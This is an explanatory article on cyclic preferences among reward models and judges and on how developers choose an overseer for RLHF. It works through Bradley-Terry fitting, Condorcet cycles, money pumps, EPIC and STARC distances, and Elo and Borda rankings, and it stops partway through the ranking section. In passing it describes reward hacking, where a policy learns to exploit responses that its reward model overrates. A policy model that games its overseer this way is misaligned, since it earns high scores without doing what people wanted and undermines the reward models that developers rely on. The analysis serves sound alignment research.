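# Intransitive comparisons among reward models and the choice of an overseer

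## Reward models, judges and cyclic preferences

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to measure how much people would like the response. Developers of large language models use reward models because people cannot rate every response produced in a training run. Developers often have several reward models to choose from, and they compare them two at a time. These comparisons can be intransitive, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. This pattern is called a cycle, and it can involve more than three models. When the leading candidates form a cycle, "the best reward model" has no obvious meaning.

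Reward models are important because of their role in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of adapting a language model to what people want. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into three steps. People compare or rate the language model's outputs, developers fit a reward model to those judgments, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. The language model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that produces responses to prompts. The standard mathematical description of these steps, as the paper presents it, assumes a single human whose desires agree with a single reward function, but in practice there are many annotators and they disagree.

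### From pairwise choices to a score

In the usual set-up an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, turns such choices into scores. It gives each alternative one strength and makes the probability of winning depend on the difference between two strengths. For responses X and Y with scores r(X) and r(Y),

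P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(Y) − r(X))).

When the scores are equal, X has a 50% chance of being preferred. The chance rises to 73% if X's score is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of an online course on RLHF, describes the fitting procedure. The builder takes a language model and adds a final layer that outputs one number at the last token of the response. For each recorded choice, the model scores both the chosen response and the rejected one. The loss for that pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's choice. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13; if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13. Training adjusts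 the parameters to lower the average loss. Builders usually stop after one pass through the data because further passes overfit. The resulting function can score responses no annotator has seen.

The procedure treats conflicting choices as noisy readings of one underlying quality. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) object that this description fails when annotators want different things. Fitting the score then combines their judgments into one collective preference, much as a voting rule does, and the loss function determines how they are combined.

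### Judges and overseers

A judge is a language model that a developer prompts to pick the better of two responses or to grade one. It usually has no special training for this. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) compares both forms. In its pointwise version, the model grades each response alone, for example from 1 to 10, and sorting the grades ranks the responses. In the pairwise version, the model reads two responses and picks one, so the developer needs a further rule, such as a vote or a tournament, to turn the picks into a ranking.

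Generative reward models fall between judges and ordinary scalar reward models, which return one number per response. A generative reward model writes out an assessment before giving a preference. *RightDiff* (2026) treats the three as separate families. Nvidia used a generative reward model to train *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), starting from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and training it further. This reward model reads the conversation and two candidate responses, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, gives each a helpfulness score and then ranks them.

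Reports on which design works best differ, but they describe different kinds of model. Lambert reports that off-the-shelf models prompted to act as judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on reward-model benchmarks, though they are easy to set up and widely used. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which used a generative reward model trained for the task, cites several studies in which such models generalised better than Bradley-Terry ones. Better generalisation lowers the risk of reward hacking, where a policy earns high scores without doing what people wanted.

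An overseer is a reward model or judge whose verdicts are used to train, select or check another AI system. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to raise the overseer's scores. In rejection sampling, a simpler method, the policy writes many responses to each prompt and is then trained further on those with the highest scores. Best-of-N selection samples N responses and returns the one the overseer scores highest, without changing the policy. In evaluation, a judge compares two systems' responses, and its verdicts decide which system counts as better.

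### Margins, transitivity and the Condorcet winner

The margin of A against B is the share of their comparisons that A wins minus the share it loses. If A wins 60% and loses 40%, its margin is +0.2, and B's margin against A is −0.2. The margin matrix is the table of margins for all pairs. It is skew-symmetric, meaning that the entry for (A, B) is minus the entry for (B, A), so its diagonal entries are zero. A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other one, so all the entries in its row are positive except the one on the diagonal. There can be at most one, since two would have to beat each other.

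Comparisons are transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. When each comparison has a probability of going either way, transitivity has weaker and stronger versions. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) gives the standard definitions. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least 50% of the time. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires at least 60%, the smaller of the two figures, and strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 70%, the larger. The weak version is enough to produce an overall ranking, possibly with ties.

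The Bradley-Terry model implies the strong condition because A's lead over C equals its lead over B plus B's lead over C. The model also fixes the exact win rate. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the odds of 3 to 2 and 7 to 3 multiply to 7 to 2, so A must beat C about 78% of the time. Data can therefore violate the Bradley-Terry formula without containing a cycle. A cycle is a more serious failure because no ranking can then agree with all the pairwise results.

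### How consistent people produce a cycle

Cycles do not require anyone to be confused. Take three annotators, Ann, Ben and Cleo, and three responses to one prompt.

| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | X | Y | Z |
| Ben | Y | Z | X |
| Cleo | Z | X | Y |

Ann and Cleo prefer X to Y. Ann and Ben prefer Y to Z. Ben and Cleo prefer Z to X. Each annotator has a perfectly orderly ranking, and each pairwise vote ends two to one, yet the majority goes round in a circle. This is the Condorcet paradox, and its margin matrix is:

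| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | +1/3 | −1/3 |
| Y | −1/3 | 0 | +1/3 |
| Z | +1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce these votes. For X to beat Y two thirds of the time, its score must be higher by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Y needs the same lead over Z, and Z needs the same lead over X. Adding these leads, X's score would have to exceed itself by 2.08, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

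Replacing Bradley-Terry with another formula would not let a reward model represent cyclic preferences. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) requires only that a reward model give the higher score, by any margin, to whichever response the majority prefers. It proves that, if there are no ties, such a reward model exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. It is enough to look for cycles of three responses. Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z, and the chain continues through further responses until the last one beats X. If Z beats X, then X, Y and Z form a cycle. If X beats Z, dropping Y leaves a shorter cycle, to which the same argument applies.

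How common such cycles are depends heavily on what one assumes about the annotators. Liu and colleagues drew random proportions for the six possible rankings of three responses and found a majority cycle in about 6% of cases. They also prove that, with three or more annotators who draw their rankings independently at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The result still holds when some responses are more popular than others, within bounds. But the theorem assumes random rankings, and people who share most of their standards will disagree far less. It also counts cycles anywhere in the set, including those that don't involve the top response. In one of the paper's examples, three responses form a cycle while a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. The fourth is a Condorcet winner, so a developer who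 needs only the top response can ignore the cycle among the other three.

Annotation data may also fail to reveal a cycle. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) treat annotators as voters and responses as candidates, and list where the analogy fails. Voters in a textbook election rank a fixed list of candidates, whereas each annotator sees a small part of an unlimited space of responses and the reward model has to score the rest. A population can thus have cyclic preferences over three responses even if no annotator compared all three pairs.

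A single person's preferences can be cyclic too. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the statistical literature, gives the usual explanation that the objects have more than one aspect of interest, and different aspects decide different comparisons. Somebody might prefer X to Y for its accuracy, Y to Z for its brevity and Z to X for its tone. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a single utility function can represent preferences that satisfy a few axioms, including transitivity, which such a cycle violates. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of the same course, says that RLHF relies on this theorem to justify a scalar reward, and argues that essentially none of the axioms hold for the preferences that annotators express.

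### Cycles over responses and cycles over reward models

In a cycle over responses, one judge compares responses to the same prompt and picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. A scalar reward model cannot do this because it gives each response a number, and if r(X) exceeds r(Y) and r(Y) exceeds r(Z), then r(X) exceeds r(Z). This is true even if the model measures several qualities before combining them into a score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) counts ArmoRM, a reward model with several dimensions, among the systems that still assume transitivity.

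A score that depends only on the prompt and the response rules out a cycle over responses. Cycles can occur when a judge reads two responses at a time, or when a generative reward model scores responses side by side. Such a reward model may give X a 4 next to Y and a 3 next to Z.

Reward models can form a cycle when an oracle compares them in pairs. An oracle is a source of verdicts treated as correct, such as a panel of people or a stronger model. Each reward model's scalar scores rank responses without cycles, but that doesn't prevent a cycle among the reward models themselves. Suppose that reward model A gives its highest score to response X, B to Y and C to Z. A developer uses each one for best-of-N selection and asks Ann, Ben and Cleo to vote on the selected responses. A could beat B, B could beat C and C could beat A, each by two votes to one.

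The oracle need not be divided for this to happen. Let one consistent expert check how often each reward model picks the better response on three kinds of prompt, with these invented results:

| Reward model | Coding | Medicine | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| C | 70% | 80% | 90% |

Reward model A is more accurate than B on two of three kinds of prompt, B is more accurate than C on two, and C is more accurate than A on two. A developer who counts kinds of prompt therefore finds a cycle, while one who pools equal numbers of prompts of each kind finds a three-way tie at 80%. Pooling can never produce a cycle when all the models face the same items and each verdict is either right or wrong, because the margin between two models is then the difference between their accuracies, and accuracies can always be ranked from highest to lowest, with ties.

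That protection disappears when each pair of reward models is compared on its own set of test items. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models this way, selecting for each pair the items on which the two models' scores disagreed most and using a language model as the oracle. They found a clear hierarchy among the ten, though the design did not mathematically guarantee one.

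Cycles matter because whoever picks an overseer from a pool usually relies on a single ranking. Luo and colleagues reduced their table of pairwise results to one list of Bradley-Terry strengths, and leaderboards of language models commonly do the same with users' votes, as *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) describes. The calculation returns strengths even when the results contain a cycle. Okahara and colleagues point out that the estimates then move towards the closest transitive approximation, and the single strength mixes real superiority with effects of the cycle. When the leading candidates form a cycle, whichever ranks first has lost to another candidate, and its position is due to something other than the pairwise results. In the invented example, A ranks first, with 82.5% accuracy, if the test set has twice as many coding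 prompts. B ranks first with the same accuracy if the medical prompts are doubled, and so does C if the poetry prompts are doubled. Whoever assembles the test set may therefore determine the choice of overseer without knowing it.

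## What it means for one reward model to be better than another

Developers use a reward model to specify what people prefer, so a better reward model should specify it more accurately. What counts as accurate depends on what human annotators contribute when they choose between responses. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three accounts of their role. On the extension account, annotators apply the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to decide. On the evidence account, they supply evidence about something independent of the designers, which may be a fact or a community's views. On the authority account, a representative group of annotators has some right to decide how the system behaves, even where there is no correct answer.

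### Extension, evidence and authority

If annotators extend the designers' judgment, the better reward model is the one that more often gives the verdict the designers would. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when recruiting annotators. This account gives a single target as long as the designers agree.

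Evidence about facts also has a single target, the correct answer, even if nobody knows it. Coyne's example is whether a model has stated a medication dosage correctly. Annotators can be wrong about this, and the better reward model is the one that is right more often. Suppose annotators compared three dosages in pairs, and the majority verdicts on which was closer to the safe dosage formed a cycle. At least one verdict would have to be mistaken, and better-qualified annotators might correct it.

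When developers use annotators to learn what a community thinks, for example about offensive language, the target is the distribution of opinion. If 70% of people find a response offensive, a model that predicts 65% is better than one that predicts 40%. Coyne therefore advises developers to keep the percentages instead of reducing each comparison to a majority verdict, and not to use agreement among annotators as a check on quality, since their disagreement is part of what the developer wants to learn. This remains a single target even if the majority's preferences form a cycle. In the earlier example of Ann, Ben and Cleo, the target is the cycle of two-to-one votes. A judge that reads both responses could predict those votes exactly, but a scalar reward model could not.

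On the authority account, by contrast, the group's decision creates the standard, which does not exist until the group decides. Coyne applies this account to political controversies, such as whether a language model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Once the group has decided, the better reward model is the one that follows the decision more faithfully and extends it sensibly to new prompts. The account therefore needs a procedure that produces a decision. A series of majority votes can produce a cycle instead, and no fact independent of the votes shows which of them to discard. Coyne calls majority rule the default way to settle disagreements, but says that the choice of rule on this account needs further moral argument.

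Coyne advises choosing an account according to the kind of question annotators face. The evidence account suits questions whose answers hold whatever anyone believes, as well as questions whose answers depend on what a community believes. It does not apply where reasonable people persistently disagree and no standard settles the matter, so there the developer must choose between extension and authority. Real annotation tasks often mix these kinds of question. A helpfulness rating combines correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so Coyne recommends collecting separate annotations for each quality. The developer must still decide how much each quality counts. Coyne observes that any single reward signal already weights the qualities in some way, even if nobody chose the weights. Until somebody sets them, one reward model can be better than another on medical facts and worse on offensiveness,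 with neither better overall.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects preferences as the target of alignment. It argues that an AI system should meet normative standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. On this view, a reward model is better or worse for a particular role, and one that suits an assistant may suit a debating coach badly. Some reward models are therefore incomparable, which is different from forming a cycle. A cycle could appear if somebody combined the results for several roles into one overall verdict on each pair, for instance by counting the roles in which each reward model did better.

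### Whether "better than" has to be transitive

The best-known argument that rational preferences are transitive is the money pump. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) traces it to a 1955 article by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. For example, a developer might hold a licence for reward model A and prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A vendor offers C in exchange for A, then B in exchange for C, and the developer accepts both trades. The vendor then offers A in exchange for B and a small fee. The developer prefers A to B even with the fee, so it pays, and it ends up with the licence it started with and less money.

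A developer that knows the vendor's plan can predict that, once it holds B, it will pay to get A back. The second offer is therefore a choice between keeping C and ending up with A minus the fee. The developer prefers C, so it stops trading after the first swap and loses nothing.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed a version that defeats this kind of foresight. The developer again starts with A. The vendor makes up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the trading:

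1. Pay a small fee and keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

The developer reasons backwards. It would accept the third offer, because it prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer therefore means getting C, and since it prefers B to C, it would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer therefore means getting B. The developer prefers A minus the fee to B, so it pays at once to keep A, which it could have kept for free. With a longer series of offers, the vendor can extract a million dollars from a developer whose preferences withstand differences of one cent. The argument assumes that the developer will stay rational, and trust itself to do so, as long as it has made no irrational choice. It doesn't assume anything about what the developer would do after a mistake, whereas an earlier money pump that also worked against developers with foresight did, and that was its weak point.

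One response is to describe the options more finely. The developer could say that keeping A for a fee is a different outcome when it could have kept A for nothing, and that it likes this outcome less than B. Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) objects that, without some limit on such redescription, no sequence of choices could ever count as irrational. The book treats two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them, and argues that this rule covers the two ways of ending up with A.

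Veit (2024) holds that the question in the title of *What to make of intransitive preferences?* has no general answer. Veit regards transitivity as an idealisation that is useful in some models and misleading in others. Economists need it to assign utilities to options, but biologists sometimes do better without it. In a model of foraging by Houston and colleagues (2007), animals choose among options that differ in predation risk and in the chance of finding food. The strategy that gives them the best chance of surviving the winter includes intransitive choices when their energy reserves are intermediate. Veit concludes that one should judge the rationality of the whole strategy, not of each choice on its own.

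This reply is weak against the improved pump. The forager's situation changes as it eats, whereas the developer's preferences stay fixed and the developer knows every offer in advance. Veit describes the simpler pump, which uses repeated trades. Veit also makes a more useful point, taken from the economist Paul Anand. Defenders of transitivity had compared "preferred to" with "longer than", but Anand compared it with results between sports teams, where a lower-ranked team may have the right players to beat the top one.

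Contests between reward models are more like games in a sports league than like one person's preferences. If A beats B in a test, that does not mean the developer prefers A to B. Veit's position suggests that a statistical model of contest results, or of a population's opinions, should allow for cycles because they may occur, while a developer that has to pick one overseer needs preferences without a cycle. The developer cannot get those preferences just by copying the list of which model beat which. The preferences need not rank every pair, however. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that rationality requires all the axioms of expected utility theory, and one alternative they list is a partial order, which has no cycles but can leave some options incomparable.

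### Comparisons that cannot cycle

If each candidate reward model gets a score that does not depend on its opponent, ranking the candidates by score cannot produce a cycle, just as a scalar reward model cannot put responses in a cycle. One such score is the reward model's distance from a known target reward. Two well-known ways of measuring this distance come from reinforcement learning research and predate the recent work on contests between reward models.

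*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance. Researchers had usually tested a learned reward function by training a policy on it and watching what the policy did. A good reward function can fail that test because the training went wrong, and a bad one can pass. Suppose a user prefers state X to Y and Y to Z, but the learned function ranks X first, Z second and Y last. The policy correctly goes to X, but if X later becomes unreachable, it goes to Z, which the user likes least.

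Comparing the two sets of numbers directly does not work either, because reward functions with very different numbers can favour the same behaviour. Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged. So does potential shaping, which assigns a value Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. Over a whole run these additions cancel, apart from a term for the starting state. EPIC converts each reward function to a standard form that removes the shaping. It then takes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen range of transitions, and the distance is

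√((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated functions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits regret, the true reward lost by following the policy that is best for the learned function. The guarantee holds only if the chosen range of transitions covers those the policies produce.

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) developed a family of distances that also ignores how a reward function divides an action's expected reward among the possible next states. STARC distances bound the worst-case regret over all pairs of policies from above and below. EPIC does neither, and its guarantee concerns only optimal policies. But STARC requires knowledge of how the environment moves from state to state, which EPIC was designed to do without. The two methods can therefore rank the same candidates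 differently. Neither can produce a cycle, because each measures all the candidates against the same fixed target.

Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that the target reward is rarely available outside benchmarks, and suggest using a proxy reward trained on a large set of human data. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the proxy is within a distance ε of the true reward, each candidate's distance to the proxy is within ε of its distance to the true reward. If two candidates' distances to the proxy differ by more than 2ε, the one closer to the proxy is therefore also closer to the true reward. With ε = 0.05, distances of 0.20 and 0.35 are far enough apart to determine the order, but distances of 0.20 and 0.28 are not. Gleave and colleagues also suggest grouping reward models that are close together, arguing that a larger group is more likely to be correct because several methods reached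 similar results. This is weak evidence when the models learned from overlapping data, since they may have learned the same mistakes.

A shared test set with known answers gives each reward model a simpler number, its accuracy. Let a₁ be 1 if A picks the better response on item 1 and 0 if it does not, and so on for all n items, with b₁ to bₙ recording the same for B. On any item, A's entry minus B's is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. Adding these differences and dividing by n gives

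(A's wins − A's losses) / n = (a₁ + … + aₙ) / n − (b₁ + … + bₙ) / n.

A's margin against B equals A's accuracy minus B's. Suppose A is right on 820 of 1,000 items and B on 790, with both right on 700. Then A wins the 120 items that only it gets right and loses the 90 that only B gets right. Its margin is 30/1,000, or 0.03, which is also the difference between 82% and 79%.

The three margins around any loop A, B, C must therefore add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive, as a cycle would require. The result still holds if some items carry more weight than others or earn partial credit, provided the weights and credit are the same for every pair. Leaving out ties changes the size of a margin but never its direction.

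Using a separate random sample for each pair weakens this protection. Suppose three reward models are equally accurate and each pair is compared on its own sample, so that either model is equally likely to win. Two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles, so the chance of finding a cycle by luck is 25%. A cycle among models of similar accuracy is therefore weak evidence of real intransitivity unless the samples are large.

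Freedom from cycles is also little evidence of how well a reward model will perform as an overseer. Skalse and colleagues point out that accuracy on a test set does not guarantee accuracy on other kinds of data. Optimising a policy against a reward model shifts the policy towards responses unlike those in the test set, which the reward model may score wrongly.

### Three comparisons that can cycle

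The shared-test-set result fails when a candidate's evaluation depends on which model it is compared with. Three simple cases with invented numbers show how this happens even if everyone knows the right answers.

**Counting prompts or domains.** Suppose people rate a response to each of three prompts, and three reward models predict the ratings on the same scale. The table gives the size of each model's error.

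| Reward model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A is closer to the human rating than B on prompts 1 and 2, B is closer than C on prompts 1 and 3, and C is closer than A on prompts 2 and 3. Each model therefore beats one of the others by two prompts to one, although all three have the same mean error. The earlier cycle over coding, medicine and poetry also came from counting the kinds of prompt each model won.

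The count does not measure how large the errors are. If A's error on prompt 3 were 300 instead of 3, all three results would stay the same, because A already loses to both other models on that prompt, but A's mean error would rise to 101.

Statisticians have argued about this way of comparing for decades. Pitman proposed in 1937 that the better of two estimators is the one more likely to be closer to the true value. Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Pitman closest equivariant estimators under multivariate scale and location–scale models*, note that Pitman already recognised that the criterion was not transitive. Yatracos (2011) reports in *Pitman's Closeness Criterion and Shrinkage Estimates of the Variance and the S.D.* that Robert and colleagues objected to this in 1993. They also objected that the criterion can depend on outcomes that are only slightly more likely than not and ignore all the others.

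Yatracos defends the closeness criterion because a few extreme misses can dominate an average. For example, if we estimate the variance of a normal distribution from five observations, dividing the sum of squared deviations by six gives a lower mean squared error than dividing by five, but dividing by five gives the closer estimate 76% of the time. The statistician C. R. Rao wanted to keep closeness as one criterion among several, except perhaps when the customer has a definite loss function, meaning a rule for how bad each error is. A developer choosing an overseer for training has some reason to penalize large errors heavily. Training rewards a policy for finding responses that the reward model overrates, so one huge error can do more harm than many small ones.

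Rules other than counting can also produce cycles. Baumann (2005), in *Theory Choice and the Intransitivity of 'Is a Better Theory Than'*, shows that two criteria are enough if small differences on one of them don't matter and large ones do. Suppose reward model A is 90% accurate on helpfulness and 70% on safety, B is 85% and 74%, and C is 80% and 78%. A developer ignores safety gaps of less than five points but lets any larger gap decide. It prefers A to B and B to C for their accuracy on helpfulness, since the safety gaps are only four points. But it prefers C to A because C is eight points more accurate on safety, which completes the cycle even though each choice looks reasonable by itself.

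Human labels are expensive, so a developer may test each pair of reward models only on the items where their scores differ most. Different pairs may then be tested on different items. Each number here is a model's score for the correct response minus its score for the wrong one, so it is positive when the model is right.

| Reward model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +0.1 | −1 |
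| B | −1 | +1 | +0.1 |
| C | +0.1 | −1 | +1 |

Each model is right on two of the three items, so all three models tie on a shared test. Suppose instead that each pair is tested only on the item where the two models' numbers are furthest apart. For A and B the gaps are 2, 0.9 and 1.1, so they are tested on item 1, and A wins. B and C are tested on item 2, and B wins. C and A are tested on item 3, and C wins.

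The cycle can persist even if one model is far more accurate than the others. Add 97 items on which A is right by 0.5 while B and C are wrong by 0.5. On a shared test of all 100 items, A now scores 99% and the other two score 2%. But the gap on each new item is only 1, so C and A are still compared on item 3, and C still wins. If each pair were compared on fifty items instead of one, A would easily beat both B and C. The maximum-discrepancy contest of Luo and colleagues chooses items by the same principle but uses many per pair, so such an extreme result is much less likely.

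**Training policies and putting their responses to a vote.** A developer can train one policy on each reward model and ask people which policy's responses they prefer. The result depends on the training method as well as the reward model. Gleave and colleagues and Skalse and colleagues both criticise tests on trained policies for this reason, and because training is expensive. Voters who want different things can also produce a cycle, as Ann, Ben and Cleo did with responses chosen by best-of-N selection. Because each policy's responses vary, a cycle can occur even when the voters agree completely.

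*On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons* (Rubinstein and Segal, 2012) gives three lotteries that show how. Each lottery can represent the quality of a policy's responses to a single prompt, on a scale that all voters share.

| Policy trained on | Quality of its responses | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 in one third of samples, 1 in the rest | 2 |
| B | 3 in two thirds of samples, 0 in the rest | 2 |
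| C | always 2 | 2 |

Voters see one response from each of two policies and choose the better one. A beats B 56% of the time, because A wins whenever its response is a 4 (a third of the time) and also when its response is a 1 and B's is a 0 (two ninths of the time). B beats C 67% of the time, and C beats A equally often. If A's best responses were worth 40 instead of 4, these win rates would not change, but A's mean quality would rise to 14.

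Rubinstein and Segal cite a theorem by Savage that the lowest of the three win rates in a cycle of this kind cannot exceed about 61.8%. In the votes of Ann, Ben and Cleo, all three win rates were 67%. For a single prompt, a cycle that strong cannot come from random variation on one shared scale. It suggests that the voters disagree or that more than one criterion is being used. The limit does not apply to results pooled over many prompts, because different policies can then be best on different prompts.

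Comparing every policy with one fixed baseline removes the cycle, since each policy then gets a single win rate. But the ranking depends on the baseline. Policy B wins 67% of the time against C and A wins 33%, so B ranks first with C as the baseline, although it loses to A directly. Using B as the baseline ranks A above C, although C beats A, and using A ranks C above B, although B beats C.

### What a cycle reveals about the candidates

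If luck does not explain a cycle, the candidates in it have different strengths. When C beats A by winning more prompts, C must do better than A on some prompts, and the same holds for the winner of every other pair in the cycle. With the lotteries, A cannot have a better chance than C of reaching every level of quality. A developer can use this information, for example by finding out which prompts each candidate handles well, but a ranking that treats the three as tied would hide it.

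Candidates in a cycle can differ greatly in quality. In the examples above, C still beat A when A's accuracy was 99% and C's was 2%, and also when A's responses were on average seven times as good as C's. The candidates can also all be good. Reward models with errors of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, arranged as in the first table, form the same cycle as models with errors a thousand times larger.

A cycle among reward models also does not imply that human preferences are cyclic, because all three cases can arise with a single consistent set of human judgments. When reward models are judged by one another rather than against human judgments, a cycle is even weaker evidence about human preferences, because the verdicts come from the candidates themselves.

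### Whether a badly defined target is to blame

The objection that a cycle only reflects a badly defined target has some merit. In the first case, a loss function that assigns a penalty to each error gives every reward model a total penalty, and the cycle disappears. In the second, the developer can define the target as accuracy on a shared set of items, and in the third, it can compare the policies' average quality.

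But the right answers were fixed and known in all three cases. The developer lacked a rule for combining the results on different prompts or samples. If the target includes such a rule, the objection is trivially correct, because the rule gives each candidate a number and a ranking by number cannot contain a cycle. It is harder to say where the rule should come from.

Baumann considers a similar proposal to give each scientific theory an overall score for goodness. He objects that this assumes a single quality behind all the criteria, and that it is unclear what goodness would be apart from explanatory power, simplicity and the other criteria. He adds that scientists can often do without a best theory, because new evidence tends to break a cycle eventually. A developer can't wait as long, because it needs an overseer before training can begin. It will end up weighting the criteria even if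 it never writes the weights down.

Whether cycles occur depends on the pool of candidates as well as the target, so a badly defined target cannot be the whole explanation. Liu and Zhou study estimators that scale with the units, so that doubling every measurement doubles the estimate. With one unknown quantity, Pitman's criterion identifies a best estimator of this kind, but with several, cycles return and there may be no best one. Liu and Zhou restore a best estimator by admitting only those that multiply one fixed estimator by a common factor for all the quantities. This removes the cycles by shrinking the pool, without changing the true values or the criterion.

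The annotators' purpose determines who may supply the missing rule. On the extension account, the designers can choose the weights themselves. For factual questions, the consequences of errors are often a guide to the weights, since a wrong dosage does more harm than a clumsy sentence.

When a reward model is meant to represent a community's views, the target can be a distribution over responses. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model should produce responses in proportions that reflect people's preferences. One version of this target is meant to be fair to groups whose combined preferences may be cyclic. They prove that the target distribution exists and is unique, but standard RLHF does not satisfy this version. A developer could score candidate reward models by how close each brings a policy to the target, and the resulting ranking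 would contain no cycles.

On the authority account, the developer has no such right to choose the weights, because the population is supposed to decide. The population could vote on the weights, but that vote can be cyclic too. Three equal groups could rank coding, medicine and poetry by importance in the same pattern as Ann, Ben and Cleo, so that each subject loses a majority vote to another. The objection therefore fails on this account, because no better-defined target exists until the population also agrees on a rule for resolving cycles.

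## Ranking methods and what they lose when comparisons are cyclic

Several rules for turning pairwise results into a ranking are already in everyday use, and they can give different answers when the results contain a cycle. Suppose that an oracle compares the responses selected by three reward models and that its verdicts give these win rates:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
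| A | – | 60% | 30% | 0.90 |
| B | 40% | – | 55% | 0.95 |
| C | 70% | 45% | – | 1.15 |

A beats B by 0.2, B beats C by 0.1, and C beats A by 0.4. The win rates are exact, so the cycle is not due to chance.

### Win rate against a fixed baseline

Comparing every candidate with one baseline is cheap. Ten candidates need nine sets of comparisons if one of them is the baseline, and 45 if every pair must meet. Here, as with the three lotteries in the previous section, the baseline determines the winner:

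| Baseline | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C (70%) | A (50%) | B (40%) |
| B | A (60%) | B (50%) | C (45%) |
| C | B (55%) | C (50%) | A (30%) |

Each ranking leaves out one of the three results. With B as the baseline, nobody compares C with A, the most lopsided pair. If the Bradley-Terry model described the win rates correctly, the choice of baseline would not matter, because a stronger candidate would do better against any opponent.

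### Elo ratings and Bradley-Terry strengths

Arpad Elo designed his rating system for chess. Each player has a rating, and the predicted chance that X beats Y is

1 / (1 + 10^((rating of Y − rating of X) / 400)).

After each game, the winner gains K × (1 − its predicted chance of winning) points and the loser loses the same number, where K is usually 16 or 32. With K = 32, a player gains 16 points for beating an equal opponent and about 3 for a win that was 90% likely.

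Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, point out that the Elo update is a step of gradient descent on the same loss that Bradley-Terry fitting uses. Elo is therefore a running estimate of Bradley-Terry strengths on another scale, where one unit of strength equals about 174 Elo points. The estimate depends on how the organisers pair the players. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) cites a finding that ratings may never converge if organisers match players by their current ratings.

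If every pair meets equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry strengths in the example are −0.134 for A, −0.067 for B and 0.202 for C, or −23, −12 and +35 Elo points. The order is C, B, A. The fitted model gets the winner wrong in two of the three pairs:

| Pair | Actual win rate | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 48% |
| B against C | 55% | 43% |
| C against A | 70% | 58% |

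All three predictions are too low by the same amount, about 12 percentage points.

### Borda and Copeland counts

The Borda count ranks candidates by their total wins. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) defines it, up to scaling, as the chance of beating an opponent picked at random. This chance is 57.5% for C, 47.5% for B and 45% for A, so the order is again C, B, A.

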